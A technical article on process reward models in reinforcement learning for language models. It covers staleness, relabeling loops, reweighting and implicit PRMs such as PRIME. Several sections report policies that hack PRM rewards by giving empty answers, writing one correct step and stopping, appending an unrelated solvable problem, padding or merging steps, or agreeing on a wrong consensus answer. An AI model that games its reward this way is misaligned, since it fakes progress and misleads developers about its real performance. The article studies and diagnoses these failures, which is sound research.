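Some policies start exploiting a PRM's errors almost immediately. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two fixed PRMs as rewards for three Qwen2.5 policies. Both PRMs started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and were trained on the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised PRM used the human labels, while the unsupervised one used a language model's estimates of where the first error was.

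With the supervised PRM alone, training collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5B model. It collapsed at around iteration 30 for Qwen2.5-7B, after the policy had written only about 15,000 solutions. These policies had learned to give empty or nearly empty answers, which the PRM scored at about 0.65.

The unsupervised PRM held up better. Both mathematics policies completed all 532 iterations with no sign of reward hacking, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% when the reward was the correctness of the final answer. A fixed PRM can therefore last through a full training run. However, Qwen2.5-7B exploited the PRM after about 100 iterations by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that the absolute value gives two cases, wrote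 them down and stopped, and the PRM scored this incomplete response 0.99.

Neither answer contains a mistake, so a PRM that only detects mistakes is unlikely to give either a low score. The training method, PURE, further favored short answers because it rewards a solution for roughly its lowest step score, so each additional step could lower the reward.

A further experiment traced the type of failure to the labels. It trained a new PRM in the same way as the supervised PRM, but with labels from the unsupervised PRM instead of humans. With this new PRM as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B no longer wrote empty answers, and instead exploited the reward by putting its entire solution into a single long step. The new PRM and the supervised PRM were trained on the same solutions, so differences in those solutions can't explain why the policies failed in different ways.

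*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found other failures with PRMs that write out their judgments as text. A 32B model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority judgment on each step became its label. The PRMs then stayed fixed while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained against their final verdicts.

Within 50 to 100 training steps, the policy was receiving the maximum reward, but its accuracy on competition problems had fallen to nearly zero. It had learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM scored the added problem and gave the answer a high reward. An ORM trained in the same way worked until about step 400, then failed suddenly.

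The PRMs would have made this mistake at the start of training if given such an answer. Rahman and colleagues stopped it by giving no reward to responses with more than one final answer or with text after the answer. With this rule, their best PRM trained a policy that averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on the true answers. If the PRM had failed because the policy had changed too much for it to judge, a formatting rule should not have helped so much.

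Other failures came from how Rahman and colleagues turned the step judgments into a reward. In one version, the share of steps judged correct made up 40% of the reward and the final verdict 60%. The policy began to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at training step 270. If the PRM rejects four steps in each solution, the share judged correct rises from 79% to 90% with no improvement in the mathematics.

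That adds only about 0.04 to the reward, but the training algorithm compares the rewards of solutions to the same problem and divides the differences by the spread of those rewards. When all the solutions get the same verdict, only the share of correct steps distinguishes them, so even a small difference in that share can have a large effect on the update.

Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps. Each step of a correct ten-step solution then earned 0.1, whereas a solution written as a single step earned 1, so the policy instead put everything into one step.

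*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that PURE uses the lowest step score because adding up imperfect rewards compounds their errors and lets the policy exploit steps with wrongly high scores. Policies trained with PURE still learned to write almost nothing. Different ways of combining step scores encourage different shortcuts, and a newly trained PRM would not necessarily remove them.

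Training on step scores alone may also collapse when the policy isn't exploiting the PRM. *PRPO* (2026) attributes such collapses to scores that fluctuate within a solution, giving the policy conflicting signals about which steps to repeat. This is a hypothesis based on observing training runs. If it is right, an up-to-date PRM whose scores fluctuate as much would cause the same collapse.

Rahman and colleagues also tested a reward that could not go stale because it came from the current policy's own answers. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem and received a reward for agreeing with their most common answer. Training still collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Keeping a reward current is therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking.

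None of the PRMs in these two studies learned from rollout-derived labels, but a policy can exploit such labels in a similar way. Setlur and colleagues' policies, for example, learned only to rephrase the question.

Some cases combine an initial flaw with a shift in the policy's solutions. Rahman and colleagues again saw the number of steps grow throughout training in a version where the PRM's step judgments decided which parts of a solution counted toward an update. As the solutions got longer, the PRM became worse at judging them and marked only a few steps as wrong. The reward rule favored long solutions, and the PRM's difficulty with them made its errors even easier to exploit.

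### How to tell staleness from an initial flaw

If the PRM's score rises while the policy's success falls, something is wrong with the reward, but the cause may not be a stale PRM. To check whether it is, a developer can save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and make new labels for their solutions.

Qiao and colleagues use an identity to separate a PRM's own error from the difference between completer and policy. The same identity can compare one policy at two points in training. If the original policy was the completer, a later checkpoint serves as the second model. The developer has both complete the same prefixes several times to estimate their success rates. A positive error means the score is too high. The next table applies this to two invented cases. One is the baker's subtraction error, which the current policy has learned to catch. The other is an empty answer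 that the policy submits as final, scored 0.65 as in the collapsed runs above.

| Text | PRM score | Original policy's success | Current policy's success | PRM's error on its original target | Error due to change in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction error | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.60 | +0.025 | −0.475 |
| Empty answer | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | +0.65 | 0 |

In the first case, the PRM predicts its original target almost perfectly, but the target is out of date. New labels from the current policy would correct it. In the second, the PRM would have scored these answers wrongly from the start, but the policy has only now begun to write them.

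The direction of the error also makes overrated actions a more likely explanation for the result of Choudhury's experiment than outdated success rates. Old success rates tend to be too low for a policy that has become better at finishing solutions. They may discourage the policy from taking steps that it can now complete, but they don't explain why its score rises while it fails more often.

If the PRM is supposed to judge correctness, the developer should have people or a reliable judge label steps from each checkpoint, and check the PRM against those labels rather than against completions. A drop in accuracy on later checkpoints would then have to come from the new prefixes, since the right label for an old prefix doesn't change.

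Fresh labels alone can't show whether the PRM does badly on those new prefixes because they are unfamiliar or because training selected the ones it overrates. To help distinguish these causes, the developer can train a comparison policy from the same starting model, rewarding only correct final answers and stopping when it has moved about as far from that model as the PRM-trained policy has. If the PRM overrates the PRM-trained policy's solutions much more than the comparison policy's, optimization against its scores is the likely cause. If it does equally badly on both, ordinary distribution shift is more likely. Cui and colleagues trained a policy on outcomes alone from the same starting model, so scoring its solutions with their frozen PRM would be a natural first test.

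Producing these labels need not take much compute. Suppose a developer takes 500 prefixes from each of five checkpoints, and completes each prefix eight times with the original policy and eight times with the checkpoint. That makes 40,000 completions. The main PRIME run, by comparison, sampled about 600,000 full solutions. Labeling can take much more work for agents, because completing an episode means acting in the environment again, and restoring the environment to the same state may be hard.

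Another test is to retrain the PRM on the policy's current solutions, using the same starting model, labeling method and number of examples as before. If the new PRM scores current solutions much more accurately, the old data was part of the problem. But the old PRM hadn't necessarily gone stale, because the current solutions may include many empty answers labeled as failures, and training on those would also fix a PRM that had scored empty answers too highly from the start.

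To separate the benefit of current data from the benefit of more data, a developer can train two PRMs on the original rollouts, adding 10,000 new rollouts from the original policy to one training set and 10,000 from the current policy to the other. If both PRMs improve equally on current solutions, the original PRM had too little data, which is one of the causes Choudhury proposes. If only the PRM with current rollouts improves, the change in the policy's solutions contributed to the original PRM's errors.

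Finally, the developer can return the policy to its original weights and train it again with the new PRM. If the policy soon learns the same shortcut, the labels or the reward rule probably need changing, because the new PRM was already trained on the policy's later outputs. If training goes well for longer than before, that supports updating the PRM, although the policy may just take longer to learn a different shortcut.

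## Can step labels be refreshed as the policy changes?

The most direct way to deal with an outdated PRM is to label new solutions from the current policy. One round works like this:

1. Sample solutions from the current policy.
2. Have the completer continue from each step, and relabel the steps from the results.
3. Train the PRM on the new labels, alone or mixed with some of the old ones.
4. Train the policy with this PRM for a limited number of updates, then start again.

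The previous section's invented example, in which the PRM overrates a rare kind of step, shows how new labels can help. At first, only 0.1% of the policy's steps are of this kind, so 10,000 labels would include about ten of them, and the PRM could easily fail to learn that they usually lead to wrong answers. By η = 10 they make up 2.9%, and 10,000 new labels would include about 290. A PRM retrained at that point has a good chance of scoring them correctly, while the policy still succeeds 67% of the time. If the developer waits until η = 30, success will have fallen to 21%. The retrained PRM will have its own errors, so the developer has to repeat the loop for as long as training continues.

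### New solutions, new completions or both

A developer can replace the generator, the completer or both. The next table shows the effect of each choice on the two invented cases from the end of the previous section. One is the baker's subtraction error, which the current policy has learned to correct. The other is an empty answer, which only the current policy writes.

| What the developer replaces | Label for the subtraction error | Label for the empty answer |
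|---|---|---|
| Generator only | Stays near 0.125 | 0 |
| Completer only | Rises to about 0.60 | None, because the old solutions include no empty answers |
| Both | Rises to about 0.60 | 0 |

The developer only needs new solutions from the current policy if the labels should measure progress under a fixed prover, as in the experiments of Setlur and colleagues, or if a judge labels steps for correctness. If the labels should predict the current policy's success, the current policy also has to complete the solutions. There is little reason to replace only the completer, since sampling new solutions takes much less compute than completing them.

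### Three rounds with a household agent

Choudhury ran three rounds of such a loop on an agent that plays ALFWorld, replacing both the generator and the completer each time. The policy and the PRM are both Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters.

In each round, the current policy plays 10,000 episodes, which Choudhury labels the same way as before. Averaging over repeated episodes requires no separate completions, because the rest of each episode serves as one. Choudhury then trains the PRM to predict these labels. Finally, the policy writes different responses to the same situation, the PRM ranks them, and an update makes the higher-ranked response more likely.

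This last stage also penalizes the policy for moving away from its predecessor. If $Q_i$ is the PRM trained in round $i$, the new policy is

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(s,a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big),$$

where KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Choudhury measures the distance from the previous policy instead of the original one because $Q_i$ was trained on the previous policy's episodes and becomes less reliable further away from them.

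In theory, the solution is the idealized update from the previous section, with $\eta = 1/\beta$. A strong penalty therefore keeps the policy's change small in each round, but these changes add up, so the policy can still end up far from where it started.

The next table extends the earlier best-of-16 results on the 134 unfamiliar tasks to all three rounds. In every row after the first, the PRM was trained on the previous policy's episodes.

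| Policy | Alone | With a PRM | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 67.9% | 3.0 points | 9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 10.4 points | 40% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 points | 21% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 2.9 points | 25% |

The policy improved in every round. The gain from choosing among responses rose after the first round and then shrank, which Choudhury attributes to limited room for improvement and to overoptimization. The last two PRMs removed a larger share of the remaining failures than the first PRM did for the original policy. This supports the first explanation, but each of the last two gains is only four tasks.

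Choudhury observed that success leveled off within each round and rose again after the PRM was retrained. But no comparison run trained the policy for just as long with the first PRM, so the later gains could have other causes.

Two other experiments suggest that the first PRM did not limit the policy's success in the first round. In one, Choudhury again trained the original policy with the first PRM, but took half of the training situations from a more successful agent's episodes. Success peaked at 82%, compared with 73.9% in the first round. In the other, a prompt encouraged the policy to try different strategies during training, and success peaked at 84%, close to the 85.8% the policy reached after two ordinary rounds. A refresh gives the policy new situations to practice on as well as a new PRM, and the new situations may account for much of the improvement.

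### Loops that change several things at once

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an earlier loop for mathematics. Its researchers expected the old reward model to become inadequate as training progressed, so they generated new training data from the current policy's solutions. They labeled this data with the *Math-Shepherd* method but don't say which model they used as the completer. They then continued training the old reward model on the new data, mixed with 10% of the historical data, and reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy.

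Reusing old data, known as replay, helps a model retain what it learned earlier, but it also keeps some outdated labels in the training set. Suppose a tenth of the labels for a certain kind of step are old, and the policy's success rate after such steps has risen from 0.2 to 0.6. The average label is then 0.56, so a small amount of replay does little harm.

The researchers ran two rounds and found a significant improvement, most of it in the first. They didn't compare this with a policy trained just as long on the old reward model. Since they changed the reward model and the anchor together, the result can't show how much the new labels contributed.

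In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved both the policy and the PRM over four rounds. They generated solutions with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible steps and repeatedly extends the more promising branches. Each finished solution adds 1 to the score of every step on its path if the answer is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. The PRM learns from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring steps, usually ones that follow the same earlier steps, so it only has to rank them.

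DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which has 236 billion parameters, wrote the solutions in the first round, and the latest 7B policy wrote them in later rounds. The table shows how many of the 747,000 training problems each search solved, then the percent accuracy on MATH-500. When a PRM is used, it guides the search for eight solutions and picks the best one.

| Round | Policy that wrote the solutions | Training problems solved | New policy alone | Round-1 policy with new PRM | New policy with new PRM |
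|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 60% | 69.6 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 2 | Round-1 policy | 67% | 73.6 | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| 3 | Round-2 policy | 78% | 75.8 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| 4 | Round-3 policy | 90% | 78.4 | 87.0 | 89.4 |

The round-1 policy column comes closest to isolating the effect of new PRMs, because the policy stays the same. Replacing the first PRM with the last raised that policy's accuracy by 11.8 points, and replacing the policy as well added only another 2.4 points.

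But better data is a more likely explanation for these gains than a closer match between the PRM and the current policy. The later searches solved more problems, and the fourth used up to 128 extra rollouts on hard ones. Matching can't be the main cause, because the second PRM learned from the round-1 policy's own solutions and should suit that policy best, yet the third and fourth PRMs guided it better after learning from other policies' solutions.

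The jump from the first PRM to the second coincides with both a switch to the policy's own solutions and a doubling of rollouts per problem from 8 to 16. Guan and colleagues blame the first PRM's weakness on too few rollouts. A direct test of staleness would be to guide the round-4 policy with the second PRM and compare the result with 89.4%.

Two further details of *rStar-Math* limit how far its results apply to reinforcement learning. The policy learned by imitating the best solutions from each search, so it was never rewarded directly for a high PRM score. From the third round on, the previous PRM gave each new step a starting score between −1 and 1. That score can count as much as one finished solution, so a step that the search visited only once could get much of its label from the old PRM. *SEEA-R1* (2025) describes a similar loop for agents that act in an environment, where the policy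 and reward model both learn from the policy's tree search.

### What does a refresh cost?

Suppose a developer samples 1,024 solutions of ten steps each and uses eight completions per step. One refresh then needs

$$1{,}024 \times 10 \times 8 = 81{,}920$$

completions. The ten starting points in each solution are the problem alone and the prefixes after steps 1 to 9, since the last step already contains the answer. If all steps are equally long, the average completion has 5.5 steps. The completions therefore contain as much text as 45,056 full solutions, or 44 times as much as the 1,024 solutions being labeled.

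The next table gives the total for 1,000 training updates, assuming that the policy writes 1,024 new solutions for each update.

| Refresh schedule | Completions per refresh | Completions in total | Text compared with the policy's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update, ten prefixes per solution | 81,920 | 81.9 million | 44 times as much |
| Every 50 updates, ten prefixes | 81,920 | 1.64 million | 0.88 times |
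| Every 50 updates, two prefixes | 16,384 | 328,000 | 0.18 times |
| Every 50 updates, two prefixes, four completions each | 8,192 | 164,000 | 0.09 times |

Refreshing the labels less often saves the most compute. Labeling two prefixes per solution is still enough to measure one step's progress if the prefixes are adjacent.

Small refreshes may not provide enough data. Each refresh in the last two schedules labels only 2,048 prefixes, whereas Setlur and colleagues used more than 300,000 per model, with 20 completions for each prefix, or over six million completions per model. A small refresh might be enough to adjust an existing PRM, but is unlikely to be enough to train a new one.

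In one of Choudhury's runs, labels from 10,000 episodes were noisy enough that success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Training became much steadier when Choudhury labeled each step with the average of its value under the current policy and its progress under an older reference policy, estimated from 70,000 episodes. Old but accurate estimates can evidently be useful alongside new, noisy ones.

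The right refresh interval depends on how quickly training goes wrong. Choudhury's agent improved for hundreds of updates with the same PRM. But *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model with each of three fixed PRMs, without using the correct answers, and accuracy collapsed within 30 to 40 steps every time. A refresh every 50 steps would have been too late to prevent this. In one run, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20 and was at zero around step 40.

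Keeping the old PRM also takes compute. In *PRPO*, using a fixed 7B PRM increased the average time per training step by 73%. A developer could use some of that compute to generate completions instead.

### Fresh completions without a PRM

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does not use a stored PRM. For every solution used in an update, the current policy writes nine completions from each prefix. The policy learns from estimates of each step's progress, which are based on the completions' success rates. The method then discards the completions and generates new ones at the next iteration, so the estimates are always current. But it needs an answer checker to score each completion, and training leaves no PRM that could later choose among solutions to new problems.

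The baseline was ordinary PPO, which trains a second model, called a value network, to predict the policy's success from each prefix. Each iteration of VinePPO was slower, but VinePPO needed many fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy.

| Policy | Time per iteration compared with PPO | Updates to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Up to 2 times as long | 2.8 times fewer | About a third less |
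| RhoMath 1.1B | Up to 5 times as long | 9 times fewer | About two thirds less |

These slowdowns are much smaller than the 44-fold increase in text calculated above, partly because writing solutions is only part of each iteration and the rest of the work doesn't grow with the number of completions. The actual solutions may also have had fewer than ten steps. For the smaller model, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared one, three and nine completions per prefix. More completions raised accuracy and sped up training overall, because the updates were less noisy.

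A value network is similar to a continually updated PRM, so its performance is evidence about refreshing. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked a value network's predictions against estimates of the true value of many prefixes, using 256 completions for each. When the network had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than guessing for most of training. Its predictions also got worse toward the end of a solution, perhaps because it had memorized the early steps, which vary less. Keeping a scorer up to date is therefore not enough to make it accurate. A PRM trained on several completions per step might do better, because it gets more information than this network, which saw only one result per solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues didn't test a PRM in its place, either fixed or refreshed.

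Their accuracy figures also suggest a way to use fewer completions. Estimates from nine completions were within 0.05 of the true value for 70% to 90% of prefixes. An estimate from nine completions can only be a multiple of 1/9, and no multiple of 1/9 is within 0.05 of one half, so most prefixes must have had values well away from one half, and probably close to 0 or 1. A developer could start with two or three completions per prefix and add more only where some succeed and others fail.

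### Reweighting old labels

An approach that takes less work is to keep the old data but give more weight to the examples that the current policy is more likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) developed this for preference training, where the reward model learns from pairs of complete responses in which a person has marked the better one.

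Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the pairs and $\pi_i$ the current policy. For a prompt $s$, a preferred response $a^+$ and a rejected response $a^-$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a^+\mid s)\;\pi_i(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_1(a^+\mid s)\;\pi_1(a^-\mid s)}.$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original policy to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight gives the same expected loss as new pairs from the current policy. This helps because the reward model has limited capacity and can't fit every response equally well. The weights improve its fit on the responses that the current policy is likely to write.

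Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model with these weights after every 100,000 training samples, and moved the KL anchor to the current policy each time. They tested the method on summarization, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often the larger model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary.

| Policy | Ordinary PPO | One reweighted retraining | Two reweighted retrainings |
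|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |

A further experiment with Pythia 1B separates the effects of some of these changes. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the anchor while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted retraining of the reward model raised it to 68.6%, and a second raised it to 71.7%. About two thirds of the total gain came from the new anchor. Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-point gain from the first retraining could be chance. The loops of Choudhury and *DeepSeekMath* also move the anchor whenever they refresh the reward model, so some of their improvement might have occurred without any new labels.

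The weights were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001 because very unequal weights would let a few pairs dominate training. A pair that has become a million times more likely then gets a weight of only 1.014. It is surprising that such a small correction would help. Retraining may also have helped because the new reward model has different errors, so the policy can't keep exploiting those of the first. Retraining with equal weights would test this, but the experiment doesn't include such a run.

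More frequent retraining made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because they also reset PPO's value network each time, and the network takes time to become accurate again.

For step labels, reweighting also has to deal with the completer. The formula above assumes that a person's preference between two responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. A rollout-derived label does depend on the model that completed the prefix. If that model is meant to stay fixed, it is enough to reweight the prefixes. If the label should predict the current policy's success, each completion $c_k$ needs a weight too:

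$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\,\frac{\pi_i(c_k\mid s,a)}{\pi_1(c_k\mid s,a)}.$$

After the baker's subtraction error, one completion in eight reached the right answer. If the current policy is 4.8 times as likely to write that completion, weighting it by 4.8 raises the label from 0.125 to 0.60 without any new sampling. But if all eight had failed, the label would be zero whatever the weights, even if the current policy corrects the error most of the time. Long completions can also get extreme weights, because the changes in probability at each step multiply.

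Reweighting can't supply labels for prefixes that the old policy never wrote. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so the formula is always defined, but a finite dataset will still leave most texts out. Suppose the old policy gives an empty answer once in a million attempts. A dataset of 10,000 solutions then has a 99% chance of containing none. If training has made empty answers common, a few dozen new samples from the current policy would probably include several.

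## Can process rewards be updated from final answers alone?

Generating fresh completions takes a lot of compute, but reinforcement learning on problems with known answers already provides one label per solution. An implicit PRM learns from these labels alone, so a developer can update it after every batch of solutions.

### How one label becomes many scores

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, build the reward from two language models, a trained model $\pi_\phi$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward of a solution $y$ is

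$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Each term is the score of one token, and the terms within a step add up to the step's score. For training, the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the total into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. With $l = 1$ for a correct answer and $l = 0$ for a wrong one, the loss is

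$$\mathcal{L} = -\,l\log\sigma(r(y)) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big).$$

Training on a correct solution makes it more likely under the trained model, and training on a wrong one makes it less likely.

For example, suppose a wrong solution has only three tokens, taken from the baker's faulty subtraction. The probabilities are invented, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio | Score |
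|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | +0.182 |
| 37 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| rolls | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| Whole solution | 0.08 | 0.0216 | 0.27 | −1.309 |

The predicted chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(-1.309)$, or 21%, and most of the penalty falls on the wrong number. Yuan and colleagues actually use $\beta = 0.05$, which makes individual scores very small. For the predicted chance to reach 90%, the trained model then has to make each token of a 500-token solution about 9% more likely than the reference model does.

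Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after $t$ tokens, $q_t$, is a kind of average over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t}\right].$$

This average gives extra weight to high rewards. It approaches the ordinary average when $\beta$ is large, as with soft labels, and the maximum when $\beta$ is small, as with hard labels. The reference model therefore serves as the completer without writing any completions.

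The equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, because it averages the learned reward $r$ rather than the answers' true correctness. The running total is accurate only if $r$ is accurate on the solutions the reference model might write from that prefix, and training will have included very few of those solutions.

With unlimited solutions from the reference model, the scores would have a simple meaning. The loss falls whenever the trained model moves probability from wrong solutions to correct ones. The best trained model would therefore write only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the reference model writes them. By Bayes' rule, the running total would be

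$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{V^{\text{ref}}(\text{prefix})}{V^{\text{ref}}(\text{problem})},$$

where $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's chance of success. In the baker's solution, with $\beta = 1$ and the completer as the reference model, step 1 raises this chance from 5/8 to 7/8 and scores +0.34. Step 2 scores 0, and step 3 reduces the chance to 1/8 and scores −1.95. An ideal implicit PRM thus measures progress on a logarithmic scale, with the reference model as the prover.

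Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. In best-of-N selection, these PRMs did better than the team's reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*. Collecting the step labels for that reimplementation took 38.8 times as much compute as training an ORM. Adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels to the implicit PRMs' training data brought no further improvement. But a PRM can do well in best-of-N selection without locating errors.

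### One iteration of PRIME

In PRIME, Cui and colleagues start the policy, the PRM and the reference model as copies of the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers, or runs tests if the solution is a piece of code.
3. A filter removes problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely.
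4. The PRM and the reference model compute a score for every token.
5. The PRM trains on the results from the checker.
6. The algorithm combines the token scores with the checker's results into one number for each token, its advantage.
7. The policy trains on these advantages, using PPO's loss.

The advantage has an outcome part and a process part. For the outcome part, PRIME subtracts the average of the other three results from each solution's result. If two of the four solutions are correct, each correct one gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. For the process part, PRIME subtracts a similar average from the token scores, then gives each token the sum of the adjusted scores of that token and all later ones.

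In the first iteration, every token scores zero because the PRM and the reference model are identical, so the policy learns only from the final answers. As described earlier, starting this way worked better than starting with a PRM pretrained on 500,000 other responses. Cui and colleagues suggest that starting the policy and the PRM from the same model largely avoids distribution shift. It also removes the need to train a reward model in advance.

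The size of the PRM made little difference. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, average accuracy was 32.0% with a PRM of 3 billion parameters, 32.6% with 7 billion and 31.8% with 14 billion.

### What PRIME achieved

The next table compares PRIME with training on outcomes alone. The figures are percentages, and the averages come from the seven rows above them.

| Benchmark | Before training | Outcomes alone, 240 steps | PRIME, 240 steps | PRIME, 592 steps |
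|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Average | 28.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 43.8 |

After 240 steps, PRIME's average score is 2.9 points higher than that of training on outcomes alone. This lead is based on an average of 38.1% for outcome-only training, calculated from the seven scores Cui and colleagues report. They give the average as 36.9%, which would make the lead 4.1 points. With three other training algorithms, adding PRIME raised the average by 1.7 to 3.6 points.

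PRIME reached the other run's final training reward in 40% of the steps, which makes it 2.5 times as sample-efficient. Each step took 680.3 seconds, compared with 530.7 for the other run. The paper reports this as 24% more time, but these figures give 28%. Almost all of the difference is the 151 seconds spent updating the PRM. Even with the slower steps, PRIME was still about twice as fast.

PRIME was also much faster than VinePPO, which generates fresh completions. When Cui and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B for 96 steps with each method, PRIME took 1.22 hours and reached 18.8% accuracy, while VinePPO took 13.94 hours and reached 18.4%.

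### How much do the step scores contribute?

PRIME gives each token the sum of all later scores, so the intermediate values cancel, as in the result of Jia and colleagues. Leaving aside the subtracted average, and without discounting, the scores from token $t$ onward add up to

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} r(y_s) = r(y) - q_{t-1},$$

where $r(y_s)$ is the score of token $s$. This is the PRM's score for the whole solution minus its score for the prefix.

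PRIME rewards the policy for a high PRM score on the whole solution as well as for a correct answer, because a finished solution keeps its score $r(y)$. Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as reward shaping, but the shaping theorem requires every finished solution to score zero.

One of their experiments suggests that this whole-solution score contributes more than the prefix scores do. They used the implicit PRM in two ways with a simple algorithm called REINFORCE. Each token received the outcome minus $q_{t-1}$ when the PRM served only as a baseline, and the outcome plus $r(y) - q_{t-1}$ when it served as a reward. The two versions differ only by $r(y)$, which is the same for every token in a solution.

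Average accuracy was 36.0% without the PRM, 36.6% with the PRM as a baseline and 37.8% with the PRM as a reward. Two thirds of the gain came from a term that can't distinguish one step from another, though this proportion is uncertain because the differences are small. The term may help by separating solutions that the answer checker scores the same, such as two correct solutions when one looks more like the policy's other successes.

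### Does the total determine the steps?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training an implicit PRM constrains only the total for a solution and leaves the split among its tokens largely undetermined. In the three-token example, suppose the trained model instead made every token 0.646 times as likely as the reference model does. The total would still be −1.309 and the loss would be the same, but "=" and "rolls" would get the same penalty as "37".

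Other solutions can help determine the split. If many correct solutions also contain "=", training on them raises its score. In the ideal case above, unlimited solutions would fully determine the split. But long solutions soon diverge, so with real training data, much of the split depends on how the model generalizes. Gao and colleagues warn that token scores may then reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

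Their alternative, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), labels every prefix with the final result of its solution, as Yu and colleagues did for their value model. It keeps the log-probability ratios but trains the average token score up to each point,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}.$$

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[l\log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\Big].$$

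The margin $m$ pushes prefixes of correct solutions above $m$ and prefixes of wrong ones below $-m$.

This loss does differ between the two ways of splitting the total. With $m = 0$, it is 0.57 for the scores in the table and 0.50 for the evenly spread ones, so training on this solution alone would favor the even spread, although it is worse at locating the error. The label shows that the solution failed but not where. The model can learn that the first token was harmless only from other solutions that begin the same way and succeed.

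Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of PRM on ProcessBench. They also trained policies with several rewards and averaged each policy's accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, the policy also learns from likely next tokens that it did not choose. The IPVRM can score these tokens without any new solutions.

| Starting model | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM | Policy: outcomes alone | Policy: PRIME | Policy: IPVRM | Policy: IPVRM, extra tokens |
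|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
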